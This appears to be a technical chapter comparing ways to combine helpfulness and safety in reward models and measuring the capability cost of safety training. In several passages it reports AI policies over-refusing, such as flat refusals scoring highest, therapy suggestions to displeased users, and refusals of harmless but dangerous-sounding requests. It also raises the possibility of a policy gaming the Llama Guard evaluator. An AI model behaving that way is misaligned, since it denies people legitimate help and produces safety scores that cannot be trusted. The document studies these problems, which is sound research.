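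They don't establish why lineage matters. In a separate test with 977 prompts, they found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model or its relatives. That could distort training, but they didn't test whether it explains the drop. The result suggests that a closer match in lineage may account for some of the improvement Skywork found when it trained a policy with its new reward model instead of an older one. The policy was a Llama model, and the older reward model descends from Google's Gemma.

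Performance also dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Reward models trained only on Skywork's data did badly when the policy trained on Tülu's prompts, even though Skywork's data had given higher benchmark averages than Tülu's with all five base models. A developer who chose the data mixture by benchmark score alone would have chosen the worse one for that policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts, instead of using the finished model.

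## Should helpfulness and safety share one score?

Helpfulness and safety data sometimes rank the same two answers in opposite orders, which mathematics and chat data rarely do. If someone asks how to pick a lock, full instructions are the more helpful response, but a refusal may be safer. A reward model with one score has to rank one above the other. Developers can score helpfulness and safety separately, which makes labels more consistent and the balance easier to adjust. But the policy still needs a single reward, so they have to decide how to combine the two scores. The published comparisons tend to favour separate scores, though most of them come from teams testing their own methods.

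### What one score does with conflicting labels

Suppose response A gives the instructions and response B refuses. Helpfulness raters prefer A nine times in ten, and safety raters prefer B nine times in ten. The dataset contains labels from both groups without recording which group gave which label, and 70% come from the helpfulness raters. The share of labels that favour A is then:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

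The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this share, so a well-fitted reward model predicts a 66% preference for A. The score gap is ln(0.66/0.34), or 0.66. With the helpfulness labels alone, the gap would be ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20.

If only 30% of the labels came from helpfulness raters, the gap would be −0.66 and the refusal would score higher. With half the labels from each group, the two responses would tie. The mixture ratio therefore determines which response scores higher, even if every rater's preferences stay the same. The fitted gap also matches neither group's opinion, since it implies a weak preference and both groups had strong ones. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not help.

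A single reward model averages the helpfulness and safety standards only when the prompt doesn't show which one applies. If the prompt makes this clear, the model can learn to reward answers to harmless questions and refusals of harmful ones.

### One model trained on both kinds of data

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two datasets through the same chat interface for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (*red-teaming*) and chose the more harmful reply. The main collection has about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

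The researchers then trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of each kind in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, meaning it usually chose the wrong response. Training on a mix of both fixed this, and the larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were less sensitive to the exact proportions.

Bai and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the weight of the harmlessness loss:

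loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest. One possible explanation is that a reward model first recognises which kind of conversation it is reading and then applies the matching standard, and that larger models are better at recognising the kind of conversation.

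The two kinds of request are fairly easy to tell apart in this dataset, because one half consists of ordinary requests and the other of attempts to cause trouble. A question about poisons is harder to classify, since it might come from a novelist or a poisoner, and even a large model would presumably fall back on something like the average above. The models trained on mixed data were also slightly under-confident, with score gaps a little smaller than their accuracy justified. Averaging alone would not produce this under-confidence, because 66% is the right forecast for labels that favour A 66% of the time.

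The conflict seems specific to safety. When the researchers added the summarisation comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues to the mixture, large reward models judged summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness just as well as separate models trained on each kind of data.

The Anthropic data also contain many examples of what to avoid but few of an excellent answer to a bad request, because the red-teamers picked the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from there. As a result, a flat refusal scores near the top. Early policies trained on these scores recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues advise others to ask red-teamers to pick the best reply instead. Splitting the reward model in two would not fix this problem, since the safety model would learn from the same comparisons.

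### Three answers and two scores

When helpfulness and safety have separate scores, how the scores are combined matters as much as how accurate they are. For example, three responses to a risky question might each be scored from 1 to 5 on both.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 5 |
| Careful answer | 4 | 4 |
| Unrestricted answer | 5 | 1 |

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, in which w is the weight of helpfulness:

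reward = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety

The refusal scores 5 − 4w, the careful answer 4, and the unrestricted answer 1 + 4w. The refusal scores highest when w is below 0.25, the unrestricted answer when w is above 0.75, and the careful answer when w is between those values.

A safety threshold avoids the need to choose a weight. If responses that score below 4 for safety are discarded and the most helpful of the rest is selected, the careful answer wins. The threshold must still be chosen, though, and a minimum of 5 would leave only the refusal.

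A threshold can also select answers that no weighted sum would. If the careful answer were clumsier and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, its weighted sum would be 3 − w. The refusal scores higher than that whenever w is below two thirds, and the unrestricted answer scores higher whenever w is above 0.4, so no value of w selects the careful answer. Choosing the most helpful answer with a safety score of at least 3 would select it, because the refusal is less helpful and the unrestricted answer falls below the minimum.

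Thresholds are more sensitive to measurement error than weighted sums. If the safety model scores a response 0.2 too high, a weighted sum changes by at most 0.2, but with a threshold the same error can move a response from rejected to top-ranked.

### Switching between two rewards

Meta chose to switch. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), it trained a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model, each with its own annotation guidelines, and combined them by a rule:

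reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Both scores run from 0 to 1 at this point. Meta then rescaled the result to keep it in proportion to the KL penalty.

Under this rule, with a cut-off of 2 on the five-point scale, the winner among the three responses above depends on whether the prompt is tagged. On a tagged prompt only safety counts, so the refusal wins. On an untagged prompt the careful answer wins with its helpfulness score of 4. The refusal gets its helpfulness score of 1, and the unrestricted answer gets its safety score of 1 because that score is below the cut-off.

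The reward jumps when the safety score crosses the 0.15 cut-off. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.90 if its safety score is 0.16. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If that rate held for untagged prompts, the rule would use the helpfulness score for 45 of every 100 unsafe responses, and that score might be high.

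*Llama 2* justifies the split by arguing that the two goals can conflict, making it harder for a single reward model to learn both. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The table gives accuracy on Meta's own test pairs. "Clear" pairs are those where the annotator rated one response significantly better.

| Reward model | Safety, all pairs | Safety, clear pairs | Helpfulness, all pairs | Helpfulness, clear pairs |
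|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5 | 94.3 | 56.2 | 64.6 |
| Helpfulness | 62.8 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 80.7 |

The safety model scores only 1.7 points higher than the helpfulness model on safety pairs, and it scores 7.0 points lower on helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness model's training mixture included safety comparisons along with open datasets, so it is already close to a single model trained for both helpfulness and safety. The safety model's 4.4-point advantage on clear safety pairs may still be worth having, since mistakes on those pairs matter most.

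Meta also found that the safety model needed some helpfulness data. This data made up 10% of its training mixture and especially improved its accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe, which were 47% of the safety pairs.

A later experiment compared a split reward with a single one more directly. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to reason about a request before answering it. They sorted the training prompts into harmful and harmless and gave each kind its own reward:

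harmful prompt: reward = 1 if h < 0.1, otherwise 1 − h

harmless prompt: reward = σ(score from a general reward model)

Here h is the highest score a moderation classifier gives the answer across all harm categories. The policy gets no reward if it doesn't lay out its reasoning in the required format.

On a harmful prompt, a refusal, a careful answer and a blank response can all earn the full reward of 1. When the researchers trained the policy on harmful prompts alone, it fell back on refusals and its responses became much shorter. The incentive to answer therefore has to come from harmless prompts. Half of the harmless prompts were requests that sound dangerous but aren't, and including these requests reduced refusals without making the policy less safe.

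Kim and colleagues recommend separate rewards, but their comparison only partly supports this. When they used the general reward model for harmful prompts too, the results lay close to the same curve of safety against refusals. Separate rewards covered more of that curve, including safer policies that refuse more, so they gave the developer more settings to choose from but no clearly better trade-off at any one of them. The researchers moved along the curve by varying the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, so the balance again depended on the mixture ratio, this time of prompts instead of labels. They tested one small model and reported this comparison only as a graph.

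### A limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Their crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Annotators gave more consistent labels when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave a single overall preference. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. More reliable labels are perhaps the best argument for separate scores, because this advantage remains however the scores are later combined.

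The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness labels train a *cost model*, C, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses:

loss = −ln σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − ln σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − ln σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

Each s is +1 if the annotators marked that response unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. As in the reward model for Eurus, the extra terms give the scores a natural zero, so a positive cost means the response is probably unsafe. Both responses can be safe, with costs of −1 and −3, for example.

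Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer sets d, and a higher value makes the limit stricter. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the left-hand side of the limit, where λ is a penalty weight that changes along the way. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also read images, gives the update:

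ln λ(new) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost, relative to the limit)

With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.5 raises λ to 1.05. A policy 0.5 below the limit lowers λ to 0.95, so helpfulness counts for more in the next update.

Requiring a minimum average safety score is a weaker constraint than requiring that minimum for every response. Suppose a policy choosing among the three responses above only needs an average safety score of 3. It can give the careful answer two times in three and the unrestricted one otherwise, which makes its average safety exactly 3 and raises its average helpfulness from 4 to 4.33. A minimum of 3 for every response would rule out the unrestricted answer. The average also covers all prompts, so very safe replies to cooking questions can offset unsafe replies elsewhere.

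For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, trying multiples of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse on both qualities than those from the moving penalty. After three rounds of the full procedure, the share of harmful responses to test prompts had dropped from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each later round also added new red-teaming prompts and fresh labels, so the drop can't be attributed to the limit alone.

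The advantage of the moving penalty may be mostly practical, in that it finds a suitable weight in one training run, whereas finding a good fixed weight takes several. If λ settles at some value, a fixed weight of that value would in theory lead to the same best policy, and the experiment tested no fixed weights between 2 and 5.

The method depends on how well the cost model separates safe responses from unsafe ones. On test data, it classified 95.62% of responses correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. The ranking labels also matter. When the researchers replaced the cost model with a plain classifier of safe and unsafe responses, the policy's harmlessness improved much less.

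Several later methods try to strengthen Safe RLHF's limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF cannot guarantee how likely the trained policy is to meet its limit, and replaces the limit on average cost with one that must hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. SafeDPO solves a similar constrained problem without reinforcement learning. Such guarantees still apply to the cost model's scores, so they cannot correct for responses that the model scores wrongly.

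### Weights that change with the prompt

A fixed weight treats a question about algebra like a question about explosives. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built on Llama 3, learns a different set of weights for each prompt. It extends the idea behind HelpSteer's attribute ratings to 19 attributes from eight datasets, including helpfulness, correctness and safety. A small network reads the prompt and assigns each attribute a weight:

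reward = g₁(prompt) × r₁ + g₂(prompt) × r₂ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × r₁₉

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Because most attribute scores rise with verbosity, the researchers first subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen so that the correlation disappears on UltraFeedback. They then train only the weighting network, using the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets.

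| RewardBench category | Bradley–Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM started from the Bradley–Terry model in this table, so size and base model don't explain the difference. But ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and preference pairs, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't compare the learned weights with fixed ones. The largest gains are in hard chat and reasoning, and the layout problem in RewardBench's mathematics pairs may inflate the reasoning gain. The results show that separate attributes can make a good reward model, but they don't isolate the effect of adjusting the attributes' weights for each prompt.

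Developers can inspect the weights and see, for example, when a response scores highly because of its length. The origin of the weights is less clear, because the network learns them from whatever preferences the ten datasets contain. If helpfulness raters and safety raters disagree about one kind of prompt, the network learns weights that compromise between them, so the pooling problem now affects the weights instead of the score. For the risky question above, a helpfulness weight of 0.1 would still select the refusal, and a weight of 0.9 would select the unrestricted answer.

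*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models that read both text and images, has a language model propose the weights explicitly. GPT-4o scores each response from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and picks one of five pairs of weights for the query, such as 1.0 and 0.0 when only helpfulness matters. It does this five times per response. A majority vote decides the scores, and the final weights shift towards whichever quality the five annotations agreed on more.

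The reward model has three outputs, for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted total, and learns them together:

loss = −(1 − λ) × ln σ(t(chosen) − t(rejected)) + λ × (squared error of all three outputs)

Here t is the weighted total, and λ sets the balance between ranking pairs correctly and matching the annotated scores. The researchers compared this joint training with two alternatives, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The figures are accuracies on validation pairs whose annotated scores differ by at least 2.

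| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | – | – | 79.1 |
| Two scores first, then a network that combines them | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| All outputs trained together | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

The two-stage model judged each quality nearly as well as the joint one, but its combined score was 10.8 points less accurate, so most of the loss must have come from the combining step. As described, the combining network receives only the finished scores, so it may have been unable to tell a dangerous query from a harmless one. ArmoRM's network does read the prompt, so this result isn't evidence against ArmoRM. The validation labels also came from the same GPT-4o procedure as the training labels, so the 96.3% figure measures how well the model imitates GPT-4o.

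Wen and colleagues also compared policies, using their own reproduction of *Safe RLHF-V* with their reward models. Their full method also trains the policy to notice risks in images, so the table includes a version with reinforcement learning alone. The first four rows are win rates, for which the untrained policy scores 50.

| Test | Safe RLHF-V | Pragma-VL, reinforcement learning only | Pragma-VL, full |
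|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V, helpfulness | 46.9 | 58.5 | 62.7 |
| BeaverTails-V, harmlessness | 57.7 | 65.1 | 67.9 |
| SPA-VL, helpfulness | 45.1 | 67.6 | 87.2 |
| SPA-VL, harmlessness | 61.5 | 53.0 | 87.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, successful attacks (lower is better) | 43.2 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
| MSSBench, safety | 52.2 | 50.5 | 55.9 |

The full method wins every comparison. With reinforcement learning alone, the policy trained with the prompt-dependent reward is clearly more helpful than the one trained with the constrained reward, but it does worse on two of the four safety measures. So much of the full method's lead on SPA-VL depends on the extra training. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the responses, which favours a policy trained to match its judgments.

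### Written rules

A developer can also write down what a good response looks like and have a language model check responses against that description. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) takes a step in this direction by replacing human labels for harmlessness with feedback from a language model. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) breaks the judgement into small statements called propositions, such as "the response contains language that criticises the user's request", and has a language model answer yes or no to each.

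The rules depend on whether the appropriate response is a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. For each kind, they rank combinations of propositions as ideal, less good or unacceptable. The system uses 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. It can therefore rank one refusal above another, such as a polite refusal above a lecture. Anthropic's red-teaming data was poor for making such distinctions. But the developer must first decide which kind of response each request deserves, and if that decision is wrong, the system applies the wrong rules to every answer.

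Rubric rewards, which spread in 2025 and 2026, apply the same idea to open-ended tasks in general. In a common form, each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For the risky question, a rubric might give 2 points for explaining the danger, 3 for answering the legitimate part of the question and 5 for leaving out dangerous details. A careful answer that does all three earns 1.0. A bare refusal earns 0.5, but so does an unrestricted answer that explains the danger and answers the legitimate part but also gives the dangerous details, because this kind of rubric is still a weighted sum. If leaving out dangerous details is a condition of earning any reward, the unrestricted answer gets nothing.

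### Who sets the balance?

Each design puts the decision in different hands and needs different labels.

| Design | Who or what sets the balance | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, mixed data | The number of comparisons of each kind | One choice per pair |
| Two models and a switch | The developer who tags prompts and picks the cut-off | Separate comparisons and a tag for each prompt |
| Reward with a cost limit | The developer who sets the limit | Two rankings, plus a safety label for each response |
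| Weights learned from preferences | The preference pairs | Attribute ratings and preference pairs |
| Weights chosen by a language model | The annotating model and its instructions | Repeated model annotations of each response |
| Written rules | The authors of the rules | Written criteria and a model judgement on each |

A single reward model is the cheapest option to label data for, but the hardest to audit, because a data team can change the balance by buying more comparisons of one kind. Written rules are the easiest to audit because anyone can read them, but their coverage depends on how well their writers anticipated cases. Where some content must never appear, a limit or a rule is better than a weight, because a weight lets enough helpfulness offset any amount of harm. A weight is more sensible when the harm is mild or uncertain, because it doesn't turn a small scoring error into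 a different verdict.

Separate scores also make it easier to change how strict a model is later. A developer can keep both reward models and retrain only the policy, whereas with one score they would first have to change the data mixture and retrain the reward model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the policy's weights unchanged too, applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

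## Does safety training cost helpfulness and reasoning?

Safety training can make a policy less helpful and worse at reasoning, even on requests that have nothing to do with safety. Scoring helpfulness and safety separately does not rule this out, because the loss occurs in the policy. In the experiments below, average reasoning scores fell by more than 30 points in some runs and not at all in others. Much of the difference comes from how developers write the safety data and what they mix with it, so they can reduce the loss, though over-refusal has proved harder to remove.

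### The alignment tax in early models

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reduced InstructGPT's alignment tax by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Bai and colleagues reported in the same year that the tax depended on model size. After RLHF, Anthropic's small models did worse on standard language tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did about as well as before or better. But some of the largest losses described below occurred in later reasoning models with 32 billion parameters.

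*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a broader study by Lin and colleagues, who found that models became worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different models, though a slight loss remained.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

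In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much training for safety reduces helpfulness, and vice versa. They took a Llama 3 model that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning and trained it with DPO on safety prompts from the Safe RLHF project, helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2, or both.

In the table, "harmless" is the percentage of responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 labels safe. "Helpful" is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of mostly ordinary requests, as judged by a language model.

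| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Safety only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| Both together | 99.5 | 54.4 |
| One after the other | 99.8 | 39.6 |

Training for only helpfulness or only safety made the other worse. AlpacaEval's requests are mostly harmless, so the fall from 50.0 to 35.9 under safety-only training means that the model answered ordinary questions less well, not just that it refused dangerous ones. Training on both together avoided that fall but left helpfulness 13.9 points below the helpfulness-only run.

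The last two runs also used more carefully selected pairs. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring safe response, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring unsafe response, or with the lowest-scoring safe one if none were unsafe. The single-aim runs appear to have used ready-made pairs, which may explain why the joint run beat the safety-only run even on safety.

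The order of the training stages also matters. In another test, with UltraFeedback as the helpfulness data, ordinary DPO scored 56.5 for harmlessness and 72.3 for helpfulness when safety came first. When safety came last, the scores were 75.1 and 62.4. The second stage evidently undid part of the first. The paper's appendix describes safety first as its usual order, but the 39.6 in the table looks more like a result from training on safety last.

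### Rewriting the prompts

To find out why helpfulness stalled, Huang, Lin and colleagues had the model answer each prompt 16, 32 or 64 times. A judge, told to ignore harm, scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. More than 30% of responses to the safety prompts scored 1, and taking more samples did not improve the distribution of scores. Joint training didn't benefit from more samples either, and helpfulness stayed between 53.0 and 54.4.

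*Multi-objective reward assimilation* (MORA) is based on the view that single-purpose prompts limit what training can achieve. If someone asks only for help with a crime, a safe response can hardly be useful, and preference pairs built from such prompts teach the policy a standard refusal. More samples don't help, because the prompt doesn't allow a good response. MORA therefore gives these prompts a second purpose.

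1. The researchers select safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is below 3.5.
2. A language model merges each one with an unrelated harmless request, in four versions. In one example, someone asks how to get another driver's car illegally towed and then asks about the distorted thoughts that cognitive behavioural therapy addresses.
3. The model answers each version eight times. Llama Guard marks the responses safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores them. The researchers drop any version whose responses are all safe or all unsafe.
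4. For each remaining version, they take the highest score among the safe responses and subtract the lowest among the unsafe ones. They keep the version with the largest gap, and those two responses become the preference pair.

If the safe responses to one version score 3 and 1 and the unsafe ones score 2 and −1, the gap between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one is 4. The best safe response will usually decline to help with the towing and explain the therapy. A blanket refusal is just as safe but less useful, so it is unlikely to become the chosen response.

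The researchers replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these pairs and trained on them together with UltraFeedback. The policy scored 96.5 for harmlessness and 79.1 for helpfulness, compared with 56.2 and 71.1 for ordinary DPO on the mixed datasets. Training on UltraFeedback alone scored 77.2 for helpfulness, so by this measure the new safety data did not reduce helpfulness. Helpfulness was lower when the two kinds of training took place in sequence, at 73.2 with safety first and 64.4 with safety last.

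It is less certain how much of the gain comes from rewriting the prompts. The joint runs with unmodified prompts and careful pair selection used HelpSteer2, not UltraFeedback, so the 54.4 and the 79.1 aren't directly comparable. In sequential training on HelpSteer2, the model trained with rewritten prompts scored 72.5 on helpfulness, compared with 39.6 without them, but it also trained on truthfulness data. Rewriting the prompts probably does help, given the size of that gap.

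The safety figures deserve more suspicion. Llama Guard helped select the training pairs and also scored the test responses, so a policy could score well by learning which responses Llama Guard classifies as safe. A model that refused every request would also score 100 on AdvBench. AlpacaEval would reveal this problem, but it would miss a model that refused harmless requests that sound dangerous and answered other harmless requests normally.

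### What happens to reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and this behavior seems easy to damage. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs. All three have 32 billion parameters and derive from the same Qwen model. The experiment used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

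The researchers compared two datasets. Every example in DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning about the request, written by a DeepSeek model. The table gives the results for one of the three models, s1.1-32B. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and the last column is the percentage of responses to dangerous questions that were harmful.

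| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered every reasoning score to below what it was before the model learned to reason. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by an average of 7.1 points, and almost a third of the model's responses were still harmful. The ten-point loss on AIME is a difference of three questions, since the test has only 30.

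On GPQA, the other two models lost about 15 points each with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point. Huang, Hu and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did little damage to this model because a related model had written it. The third model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points with SafeChain, and its share of harmful responses went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The researchers conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But LIMO became no safer with SafeChain, so such a trade-off can hardly explain its loss in reasoning.

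### Conflict, poor data or forgetting?

Safety and helpfulness conflict on some requests, such as the earlier question about picking a lock, but studies often attribute every loss of capability after safety training to this conflict. To isolate this cause, a researcher would keep the requests fixed, search widely for responses that score well on both aims, and train on the best of them. Any remaining loss would be evidence of a real conflict. Huang, Lin and colleagues came close by sampling up to 64 responses per prompt, although all of them came from one model. A direct conflict is hard to imagine in mathematics, because a model can refuse harmful requests and still solve problems correctly.

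Poor safety data, rather than safety training itself, could cause the damage. Training on a thousand examples that all contain the same short thought may teach a model to stop thinking on any subject. The right control for this keeps the requests and verdicts the same and changes only how the examples are written. Comparing DirectRefusal with SafeChain does not provide that control because the two datasets contain different requests.

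The decline in reasoning may also come from forgetting, since any narrow training can weaken skills that it doesn't exercise. The next section covers this problem for other kinds of training. A control run could test this explanation by using an equally narrow dataset unrelated to safety, with the same number of examples, the same length and the same number of passes. For example, it could use 1,000 cooking questions, each with one fixed thought and a one-line answer. If reasoning fell just as far, the safety content would not be the cause. Neither of the two Huang teams' studies included such a run, nor did the two studies described below, so it is unknown how much of the safety tax is specific to safety.

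### The same refusals in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) controlled for poor data. They used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the table above, and three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Before training, they prompted the model to rewrite the reasoning and answer in every example in its own words. They kept the original if the output exceeded 5,000 tokens or contained comments on the task instead of a rewrite.

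For each dataset, they then trained one model on the original version and another on the reworded version. Before this training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and 38.3 on three safety tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, reworded | Safety, original | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
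| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewording recovered 30 points with DirectRefusal and lowered safety by about three points. Since the requests and the decision to refuse stayed the same, much of the original loss must have come from how the examples were written. STAR-1, whose examples already include reasoning about each request based on written policies, gained only 3.4 points. The experiment can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar style from that of a lack of reasoning, because rewording a fixed one-line thought can also make it longer and more varied. Between 9 and 16 points of the loss remained in every case, so forgetting may also have contributed.

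Xie and colleagues also found that the further a model's answers to mathematics problems drifted from those it gave before safety training, the lower its accuracy tended to be. When they increased the original DirectRefusal data from 100 to 600 examples, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second experiment, they kept 600 examples and raised the reworded share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments include a run on 600 original examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. If the settings and tests were the same, single runs can differ by more than ten points, so the 3.4-point gain with STAR-1 could be chance.

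The best evidence that safety training doesn't have to weaken reasoning comes from a run reported by Xie and colleagues. They trained a model on reworded DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, which limits how much the model can change by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Safety rose from 38.3 to 98.7, and reasoning rose from 57.8 to 59.2. The matching run with the original wording left all three safety scores unchanged, so the model apparently learned nothing from it, and comparing the two runs can't show what the rewording contributed.

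### Protecting reasoning during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on its own responses, so another model's style is less of a problem. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used it on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. After brief fine-tuning on 100 examples, GPT-4o served as a generative reward model and scored four qualities:

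- whether the reasoning recognises the danger in a request
- whether the response is free of harmful content
- whether the reasoning and the answer agree
- whether a refusal comes with useful advice

In a sample of responses, people agreed with GPT-4o's scores at least 90% of the time on each quality.

The same training run includes problems in mathematics, code and other subjects, most of them with verifiable rewards. Like OpenAI's pretraining mix, these problems keep training the policy on skills it might otherwise lose, but they do so through reinforcement learning.

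Sun and colleagues also correct the safety updates themselves. Each kind of data produces a gradient, and training moves the weights a small step against it to lower the loss. Write s for the safety gradient and r for the reasoning gradient. If their dot product is negative, a step that lowers the safety loss raises the reasoning loss. The method then removes the part of s that opposes r:

corrected s = s − (min(0, s · r) / |r|²) × r

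Suppose s is (1, −3) and r is (1, 1). Their dot product is −2, so a safety step with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the reasoning loss by about 0.2. The squared length of r is 2, so the correction adds (1, 1) to s and gives (2, −2), whose dot product with r is zero. The corrected step leaves the reasoning loss roughly unchanged and still lowers the safety loss, by about 0.8 instead of 1.0. This correction is the smallest change to s that removes the conflict. When the dot product of s and r is zero or positive, the formula leaves s as it is.

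A severe conflict would remove most of the safety gradient, so at each step the researchers draw a pool of reasoning problems and keep those that conflict least with safety. A likely drawback is that this leaves out the problems that conflict most, which presumably exercise the skills most at risk from safety training.

Sun and colleagues describe the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", but their proof supports a weaker claim. It shows that the safety steps do no harm to a first approximation, and that the total loss is at most a sum of smaller terms that grows with the number and size of the steps. The proof covers only the reasoning tasks in the training data.

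The researchers removed each part in turn from the 7-billion-parameter version. WildJailbreak measures resistance to disguised harmful requests, and BSA combines the safety of the reasoning and the answer.

| Version | WildJailbreak | BSA | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.2 | 31.7 | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| No reasoning data | 99.2 | 61.9 | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| Reasoning data, no protection | 97.2 | 68.7 | 90.6 | 32.5 |
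| Full method | 98.4 | 78.0 | 93.1 | 33.7 |

The protection raises the mathematics score by 2.5 points and the coding score by 1.2. The coding gain is only two of LiveCodeBench's 166 problems, which could easily be chance. The full method also solves ten fewer coding problems than the starting model, so safety training still reduces coding performance. The protection most improves BSA, a safety measure, which is surprising because it only ever weakens the safety gradient.

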